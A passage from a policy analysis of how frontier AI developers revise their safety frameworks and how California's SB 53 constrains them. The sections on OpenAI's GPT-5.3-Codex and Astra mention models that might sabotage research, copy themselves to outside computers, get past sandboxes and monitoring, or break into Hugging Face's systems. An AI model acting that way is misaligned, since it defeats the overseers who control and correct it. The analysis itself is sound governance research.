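One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the results individually and accepted the others after spot-checking 45. Claude models also did the reliability checks, including three fresh runs, a blind re-coding of 249 disputed cases and a second coding of a sample of 50. No person other than Zhu coded anything independently, and Zhu had also designed the rules and formed the hypothesis.

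The checks were still informative. Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two models that coded the sample scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's final codes on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. The latter scores are below the 0.667 minimum that Krippendorff sets for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements about announcement were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. The finding about weakenings depends on that distinction, which is a further reason to treat the finding as tentative.

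The overall share of changes without a clear announcement (the strict rate) looks less sensitive to the coder's judgement than the share with no mention at all (the lenient rate). As Zhu worked through the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

Claude models coded Anthropic's documents, which supplied 165 of the 392 changes. If the models read Anthropic's accounts charitably, they would have made the company look more open. But the overall result doesn't depend on these documents. Without them, the strict rate is 66% and the lenient rate 35%. The comparison between Anthropic and other developers is more vulnerable to this possible bias, and models from one family may also misread any developer's text in the same way. Zhu has released the materials for the sample, so human coders or another company's model could check the coding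 fairly cheaply.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would monitor models in training and pause if one became as capable as a model that needed stronger security than the company had in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is much narrower. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that some of the old unilateral commitments became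 recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic published a long post on the day. The word "pause" doesn't appear in it, but the company wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" and separating its own plans from its advice to the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* still reported in its first sentence that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported the condition about competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. Critics could make this argument because Anthropic had disclosed the changes.

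The pledge was one of 86 material changes. Zhu found that Anthropic had announced 28, partly announced 31 and omitted 27. Anthropic dropped, without mention, its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but weren't yet understood well enough for a formal threshold. Its plans for security audits, which had included independent validation and tests by outside experts, now appear in looser form in a separate compliance document, but nothing in the account connects the two. Anthropic had also promised a full assessment whenever a model reached four times the "effective compute" of its predecessor, a measure of training scale that accounts for better methods. It announced a new schedule of Risk Reports every three to six months but didn't say that it had removed the old trigger.

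Zhu may even have been generous to Anthropic in coding this change. Version 2.2 included a promise to delete a model's weights in certain security situations, and version 3.0 doesn't. Zhu first coded the removal as partly announced and later as announced, based on the passage about more realistic unilateral commitments, but readers couldn't have learned from that passage that Anthropic had promised to delete weights.

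Anthropic had begun to loosen its original pledge sixteen months earlier. Version 1.0 required the company to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, if a model needed third-level safeguards that Anthropic couldn't yet provide, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve substitute measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the account Anthropic published at the time.

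Anthropic can still pause without the pledge, and it added a sentence to version 3.1 to make that clear. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Under version 2.2, outsiders could have judged when a pause was due by comparing Anthropic's conduct with a stated condition. Now, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, they have to wait for it to announce a pause.

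### A lost number and a replaced file

DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development so that progress ran substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". Version 3.0 (September 2025) requires that the model "has been used" in this way and compares progress with "historical rates". In its announcement, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu codes the change as a weakening that was partly announced.

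The "e.g. 2x" was the only figure for the size of the speed-up, and the revision also removed the years that fixed the baseline. The loss is arguably material, even though the figure was only an example and Zhu's rules treat the loss of an example as immaterial if the rule behind it stands. The loss of "can" may matter more. Under the old wording, a test could show that a model had reached the threshold before anyone used it for research, whereas the new wording appears to require that the acceleration has already happened.

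In these cases the developer at least gave the new text a new version number. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as DeepMind's correction of a contributor's surname, but Meta's were substantive. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February, with a different file that had the same version number and date. Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what the framework covers, so the framework no longer applied to models that only equal the most capable ones available. It also changed the trigger for withholding a model from contributing to "a catastrophic outcome" to contributing to "a threat scenario".

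Meta published no account of these edits, and the silent revision rate doesn't count them because it compares only labelled versions. Two researchers could each have cited "version 1.1" correctly and disagreed about which models it covered. A year later, Meta disclosed a larger change in the changelog for version 2, which stated that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

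### When the old text is gone

Anthropic keeps all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online. It also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. That framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu looked for the first three, Anthropic had withdrawn them from the website that hosts the document.

In its changelog entry for March 2026, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in all four categories of severe risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the December text, readers can't tell whether the company raised or lowered the tiers. Readers can check a changelog only if they have the earlier version, which is one reason watchdogs archive copies.

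### The case for revising often

Developers have good reasons to change their frameworks. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" and says that its fixed thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

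Some rules also work badly in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, because its staff had used the time to improve the tests. It lengthened the interval to six months. This weakened the rule, but critics can still accept the reason for the change.

Anthropic's argument about competition is more contentious. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage of version 3.0 in which the company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic adds that some of the security it had envisaged for later models is beyond what any single company can achieve. It could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but says this would have undermined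 the policy's purpose.

But other developers can reason the same way. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks already tie safeguards to what competitors do, and warned that a developer that lowers its standard also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think the company was binding itself. On his account, the framework stated current policy, and outsiders who treated it as a guarantee had misread it. He may be right about the text, but a regulator deciding how closely to watch a company needs to know whether its framework is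 a guarantee or only current policy.

Frequent revision can also make each change easier to follow, because readers have fewer changes to search through at a time. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy had five material changes and a redline, while version 3.0 had 86 and no redline. But readers also have to keep up with more versions, and Anthropic revised its policy four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026.

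### Listing every material change

None of these reasons for changing a commitment justifies leaving the change off a list. Zhu therefore proposes an enumeration duty, under which developers would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. For OpenAI's 2025 revision, one entry might have read: "Promise to continue enabling external research and government access: removed. Nearest replacement: a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Weaker."

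The work involved seems modest. Zhu, a single researcher with help from AI models, did it for twelve revisions, and a developer's own staff would know what they had changed. Anthropic already does something similar for the non-binding goals in its safety roadmap. Its archive page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the wording of a goal as it stood on 19 February 2026 and records when the company completed it and removed it from the roadmap. Anthropic gave readers no such record for the firmer commitments it dropped in version 3.0.

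It is harder to settle who decides which edits are material. A developer that considers an edit a clarification will leave it out of its list of changes in good faith, as Anthropic did with some of the edits in version 3.1. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but readers would then have to separate important edits from punctuation changes. Requiring both a list and a redline would cover most of the gaps, since readers could check the redline for edits missing from the list. Coders agreed closely on which edits were material, which suggests that a regulator could write a workable definition.

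Such a duty would also have to cover edits made under an unchanged version number, or a developer could avoid it by doing what Meta did in early 2025. And it would have to require developers to keep every superseded version available, because readers can't check a list of changes against a text the developer has taken down.

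## Rules changed or reinterpreted around a model release

A developer can list every change to its framework and still make one so close to a release that outsiders have no time to respond, as Anthropic did in May 2025. It can also leave the text unchanged and explain, on the day it releases a model, that the text requires less than critics had thought, as OpenAI did in February 2026. In both cases, critics suspected that the company had changed or interpreted the rule to suit the model.

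### A footnote and a release eight days apart

Claude Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to get the company's third-level protections, known as ASL-3. Eight days before releasing the model, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which concerns theft of model weights.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Published version 1.0 of its policy, with a promise to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third |
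| 15 October 2024 | Published version 2.0, in which the levels describe sets of safeguards and no longer describe models |
| 31 March 2025 | Published version 2.1, which dropped a promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| 14 May 2025 | Published version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard |
| 22 May 2025 | Released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections |

Version 2.1 required Anthropic to control "most insider risk" and let it disregard only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 narrowed the requirement to "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has standing access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard.

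"Sophisticated" is an odd word here because the definition depends on access, not skill. An ordinary engineer counts as a sophisticated insider if they can request access for an afternoon, but a gifted hacker in the sales department without such access counts as a basic one. The standard therefore still covers the employees with the least opportunity to steal the weights. Anthropic also kept "internal employees" in the main text's list of attackers it must protect against, so a reader who skips the footnote would miss the exclusion.

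On its policy page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". It considered misuse of the running model a more likely danger than theft. Critics doubted that the change was minor. Its significance depends on how many employees can get access, but Anthropic's footnote doesn't give a number or specify which systems count. These employees could be a large share of the technical staff, since the company's engineers work on models all day. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal gangs, which the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account.

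The timing raised a more serious suspicion, that Anthropic's security met the new footnote but not the old one. Under its policy, if the company couldn't rule out that a model needed third-level safeguards, it had to put them in place or approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. It aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month of finding that a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, so staff were probably already assessing Opus 4 when the company changed the footnote.

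The same dates also fit an innocent explanation. Anthropic may have relied on interim measures until 14 May, or it may have met the old rule but come to think the effort pointless. The redline can't show which explanation is right, because it records only what the rule was on each date, not how secure the company was.

Anthropic kept its promise to update the public text before any change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. It also published a redline, which made the change visible. But it had not promised a minimum notice period, so it could have kept its promise by publishing the new text an hour in advance. Eight days was too little notice for outsiders to find the footnote, work out its effect and get an answer from the company before the release.

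### The promise to define the fourth level

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, accused the company of abandoning an older commitment. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. The promise covered the capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching them. Anthropic was now applying third-level protections, and Obsolete could find no public definition of the fourth level.

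An Anthropic spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define thresholds for the fourth level. The policy did contain such thresholds, including the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic wrote only that it expected such a model to need fourth-level safeguards, and that it planned to explain those safeguards in a future update. Obsolete was also right that the warning-sign evaluations were missing.

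Obsolete then corrected its account of how Anthropic had disclosed the change. According to the corrected article, the main version history doesn't explicitly flag the dropped promise, but a redline linked from the same page discusses it. This discussion is probably the changelog entry for 31 March 2025, which Anthropic reprints at the end of version 2.2. There, Anthropic says it has "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

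Anthropic had therefore dropped the promise openly, and given a reason, 52 days before the release, though "quietly" is still a fair description of how it told people. Someone who read the full changelog in April could have objected in time, but the summary on the policy page describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and gives readers little reason to look further. The company's spokesperson pointed to a different revision.

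The parties still disagree about whether Anthropic was entitled to withdraw the promise. A promise to act before reaching a certain point offers little assurance if the company can cancel it shortly beforehand. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up and describes as independent. This process may prevent careless changes, but the public has no say in them and gets no warning.

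It is also unclear whether Anthropic had reached the third level. It applied the protections to Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional" step, without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. A commenter on Obsolete's article asked whether the company had therefore technically kept its original promise. If it had, a developer could put off such a duty for as long as it kept its classification provisional.

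### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The company had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other things, that a model rated High in cybersecurity have safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These guard against harm that the model might do on its own initiative while the company's staff are using it, such as sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

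In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that this part of the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High rating in cybersecurity came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, so on its reading the requirement didn't apply.

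Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

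OpenAI's framework sets out the rules for High cybersecurity capability in one row of a table, with separate columns for the capability, the risk and the safeguards. The disputed words, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The safeguards column, which contains the requirement itself, doesn't mention autonomy.

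The layout gives OpenAI's reading some support. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader can reasonably match each safeguard to a risk beside it. The only risk in that row that concerns the model's own conduct mentions autonomy. A separate table entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has a High rating in any category, which makes most sense as a rule for models with both long-range autonomy and a High rating.

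But OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column. It limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, and it could have added autonomy in the same way. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that OpenAI might make in a report on misalignment safeguards. This suggests that OpenAI originally expected to argue that a model lacked autonomy in a formal report, which its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, would assess. Under the 2026 reading, OpenAI does not have to write the report if the model lacks autonomy.

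At least one outsider had read the rule more strictly before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, describes cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". This is a passing remark in a longer assessment, so it is weak evidence. On balance, the Midas Project's reading seems more natural, though OpenAI's isn't far-fetched.

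### Whether the model was autonomous

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, it was exempt only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy.

The evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the company thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on hard cybersecurity tasks. But it solved none of the multi-stage operations in a test by the security firm Irregular. Apollo Research reported low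 rates of covert misbehaviour but strong skill at sabotage. OpenAI's argument for the exemption rested mainly on what the model couldn't do, and Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments of that kind.

OpenAI also assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model had no long-range autonomy because it had no firm evidence of it. If it had applied the more cautious rule to both, the safeguards would probably have been mandatory even on its own reading. They would also have taken some work, since OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's activity only afterwards, wouldn't be adequate for the required report.

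The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on the case appears to have followed. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). When OpenAI announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and didn't mention the disputed passage.

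### Lower safeguards because of a rival

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements without revising them. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its safeguards for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

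Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions the next day. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that none of the company's safety promises was fixed. OpenAI had anticipated the objection, and presented its promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival as a way to avoid such a race. That promise limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but the limit depends on the rival. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with very few, and only its own judgement about overall risk would require more.

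Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause with a looser trigger. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival was only on track to pass a threshold imminently without equivalent measures. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of its clause. Since it promised to acknowledge any adjustment, it most likely hasn't made one. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI didn't promise to acknowledge this step publicly. The group could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model had already raised the baseline. If OpenAI regarded this as an ordinary assessment and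 not as a use of the clause, outsiders would see only that the group had found the safeguards sufficient.

### A rewrite announced after the threshold

OpenAI wrote in the same framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. For cybersecurity, the current text requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

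Critics argued in July 2026 that OpenAI had already passed that point. Some of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), a lawyer at Encode and the founder of the Midas Project said that an internal model seemed to meet the Critical definition. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's specific questions about those models.

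On 7 August the company itself determined that a different model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter isolation and monitoring for the company's research, and said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations, but it published no draft and gave no date. It had expected to have new rules before reaching the threshold, but at this point it had only announced that it would write them.

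OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. But some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. This complied with the rule to halt development only if safeguards described in a blog post count as "specified" and as meeting a Critical standard, and OpenAI didn't address this in the post. The question still mattered when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, because the system card cites only the "current" framework.

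None of this shows that OpenAI behaved recklessly. It slowed its work at considerable cost, and most of the changes it described in August made its practice stricter. But an outsider who wanted to judge the Astra release had only the rule OpenAI was replacing and a blog post about current practice, without the text of a new rule.

### Notice periods

A fixed notice period would deal with late revisions most directly. A framework could, for example, let stricter rules take effect immediately but weaker ones only after they had been public for 30 days. Anthropic would then have had to meet the old insider standard for Opus 4 or delay the release by 22 days, to 13 June.

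Three weeks is a long delay in this industry, and if Anthropic was right that insider theft added little risk, waiting would have made nobody much safer. A developer could avoid most of the delay by publishing a change as soon as it saw the need, but it might also loosen rules before it had any evidence for doing so, in case it needed the change later. The requirement would also need an exception for emergencies, such as the discovery that a required control was itself dangerous. To stop developers from calling every deadline an emergency, the exception could require a published reason and the agreement of someone outside the company.

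A 30-day notice rule wouldn't have prevented the argument over the fourth safety level, because Anthropic had dropped that promise 52 days before the release and would have complied. But the company did not plainly say, on the page that people read, that it had withdrawn a commitment. A notice period works only if it starts with something like the list of weakened commitments that Zhu proposes.

A rewrite like OpenAI's is harder to fit into such a scheme, because a new framework will usually be stricter in some places and looser in others. The developer would have to separate out the stricter parts and apply them first. This would add work at a bad time, but it would let the company respond to an alarming test result the same day without using the occasion to drop inconvenient rules.

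### Which version governs a release

A developer could also hold each model to the version of its rules in force when the developer begins its full assessment of the model or starts using it widely among its own staff, whichever comes first. Any later weakening of the rules would then apply only to the next model. Using the release date instead would let a company revise its rules the day before. It would also be too late for a rule about use inside the company, like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

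The drawback is that the developer might have to finish an assessment under a rule it now knows to be wrong, perhaps with a test that no longer measures anything useful. It could avoid this by adopting the new version and reporting the result under both. For Opus 4, Anthropic could have done this in one sentence stating whether its security met the version 2.1 footnote on the day it decided to apply third-level protections. Answering "no" would have been embarrassing and might have revealed something about the company's weak points to a thief, though the new footnote had already hinted at them. Reporting under both versions is probably the easiest of these remedies, and it would have addressed the main suspicion about version 2.2. Readers would still have had to trust Anthropic's answer unless someone with access to its records confirmed it.

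### A public record of interpretations

Neither remedy would have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI didn't change the text of its rules. Every set of rules needs interpreting. Where version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Until then, outsiders may not know that there was a question. OpenAI did publish its interpretation, but on the day of the release, too late for anyone to contest it beforehand.

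A more useful record would be a dated public list of such decisions. Each entry would give the passage, the chosen reading, the reason for it, and the test for whether the condition holds. A developer could rely on a lenient reading only if it had published that reading before it began assessing the model. Otherwise, the stricter reading would apply. Similarly, courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it.

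Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to write the report on misalignment safeguards and improve its internal monitoring, or else limit how widely its staff used the model. As a rough guide to the expense, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it introduced in August adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Developers might also respond to such a rule by writing weaker commitments, with "may" in place of "will", to limit what they can be held to. That would be a loss, but readers could at least see it in the text.

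The record should also cover decisions that take rivals into account. OpenAI could state in each system card whether other companies' models had affected its view of which safeguards were sufficient. This would take almost no effort and would close the gap in disclosure between its adjustment clause and its ordinary assessments.

A developer could adopt all of these rules voluntarily, but it could then remove them like any other commitment, including shortly before a release. The rules would be more dependable if a law or regulator imposed them.

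## What the law requires developers to publish and to explain

Developers can't change their legal obligations just before a release. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material changes to it. The European Union asks developers for much more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator in confidence. New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

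### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train a smaller model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

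Outsiders can often find out a company's revenue but seldom how much computing power it used. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

The law is also limited to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably fall outside this definition, because any harm it did was spread over many separate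 conversations.

### A framework that binds the company that wrote it

A large frontier developer must publish a framework and "comply with" it, so a promise that used to be voluntary becomes a legal duty. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. California doesn't set thresholds or require any particular test. A developer could arguably cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it decides case by case whether to use them.

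The legislature declared that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It has standardised the topics, but each developer still decides what to say and promise about them, and can reduce its risk of breaking a promise by making fewer.

It is also unclear which document counts as a company's framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework by its function, as written protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a separate compliance document alongside their better-known policies. A company could argue that only the compliance document is binding, and the state could reply that the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework also fits the definition. The answer determines whether a company must justify changes to the policy that most people read. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

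### The report due at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

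This is a useful minimum, and it would have stopped a large developer from releasing a frontier model with no safety documentation. But SB 53 doesn't expressly require any of the five details that an outsider needs to check a safety claim, such as the checkpoint tested or the version of the framework. It requires the model's release date but not the date of the test. OpenAI cited only its "current" framework in the Astra system card, which is probably as much detail on that point as the law requires.

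The developer also has a large say in when it owes a new report. Its framework must describe how it determines that a model has changed enough to need one, and the statute doesn't define how much change is enough. A strict company might report after any further training that moves a dangerous-capability score by a few points, while a lax one might report only for a new generation of model. Changes to a filter or a system prompt probably don't count under either approach, because the duty concerns modified versions of the model.

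A release means making the model available to a third party. Lending it to evaluators or using it inside the company doesn't count, so a developer can work with a new model internally for months before having to publish anything about it.

### Thirty days to justify a change

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the modified version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

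The duty applies whether or not the developer changes the version number. If SB 53 had been in force in early 2025, Meta would probably have had to give reasons for the new text it published under its old version number.

The law does not define "material" or set a standard for a justification. A reason as general as the "evolving threat models" that Anthropic cited for its new risk tiers in March 2026 might satisfy the law.

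The wording of SB 53 gives some support to the view that a developer must justify every material change in a revision, not just the revision as a whole. A developer that makes "a material modification" must give a justification "for that modification", so one that makes ten arguably must give ten. The legislature also asked courts to read the act liberally in light of its purposes. If California's Attorney General took this view, SB 53 would already require something close to the list of changes that Zhu proposes. Developers don't seem to have read the act that way. Zhu found no fall in the share of silent changes after it took effect, although there were very few revisions to compare.

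Even on the strict reading, a developer can give its reason for a new rule without quoting the old one, and it doesn't have to keep the old version online.

### False statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban presumably covers blog posts, interviews and changelogs, since it isn't limited to formal documents.

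A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith alone does not excuse a careless claim. Legislators added this exception late, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The exception covers only statements. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics accused OpenAI of ignoring a safeguard required by its own framework. A reasonable misreading of the rule could excuse OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but not the breach itself, if a court found one.

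The ban might also cover some misleading accounts of revisions. If a developer announces "minor clarifications" to its framework when it has dropped a promise to delay dangerous releases, that is arguably a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer that leaves the dropped promise out of an otherwise accurate list of changes is harder to accuse, and one that publishes no account hasn't made a statement. The state would have to rely on the duty to justify material changes instead.

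A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ban gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The objection has some merit, although large developers must still publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and the good-faith exception protects honest mistakes. Much of what the public knows about these companies' thinking comes from material they didn't have to publish, such as the long technical sections of system cards, and a cautious lawyer might well cut those down.

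California both bans false statements and requires disclosure, which seems right, since outsiders can't check a developer's claims as easily as they can in Grossman's model. Even so, few false statements will come to light under these rules unless someone with access to the company's records notices them.

### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

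This arrangement is sensible for dangerous details such as virology test problems, because readers can see that something is missing and the state can later ask for it. But a developer only has to mark gaps in what it has written, so if its framework never specified a numerical threshold, it has nothing to redact or explain.

### What a breach costs

A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The Assembly's analysis shows that an earlier draft had a maximum of $10 million.

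A million dollars is a small sum for a company of this size. One with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The total could grow if a single lapse counts as many violations, such as one for each day a justification is late, but the legislature didn't specify how to count them. A public lawsuit in which the company has to produce its records is probably a stronger deterrent.

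Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report at release and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. To punish a smaller one, the state would have to rely on another law.

### The European Code and the companies that signed it

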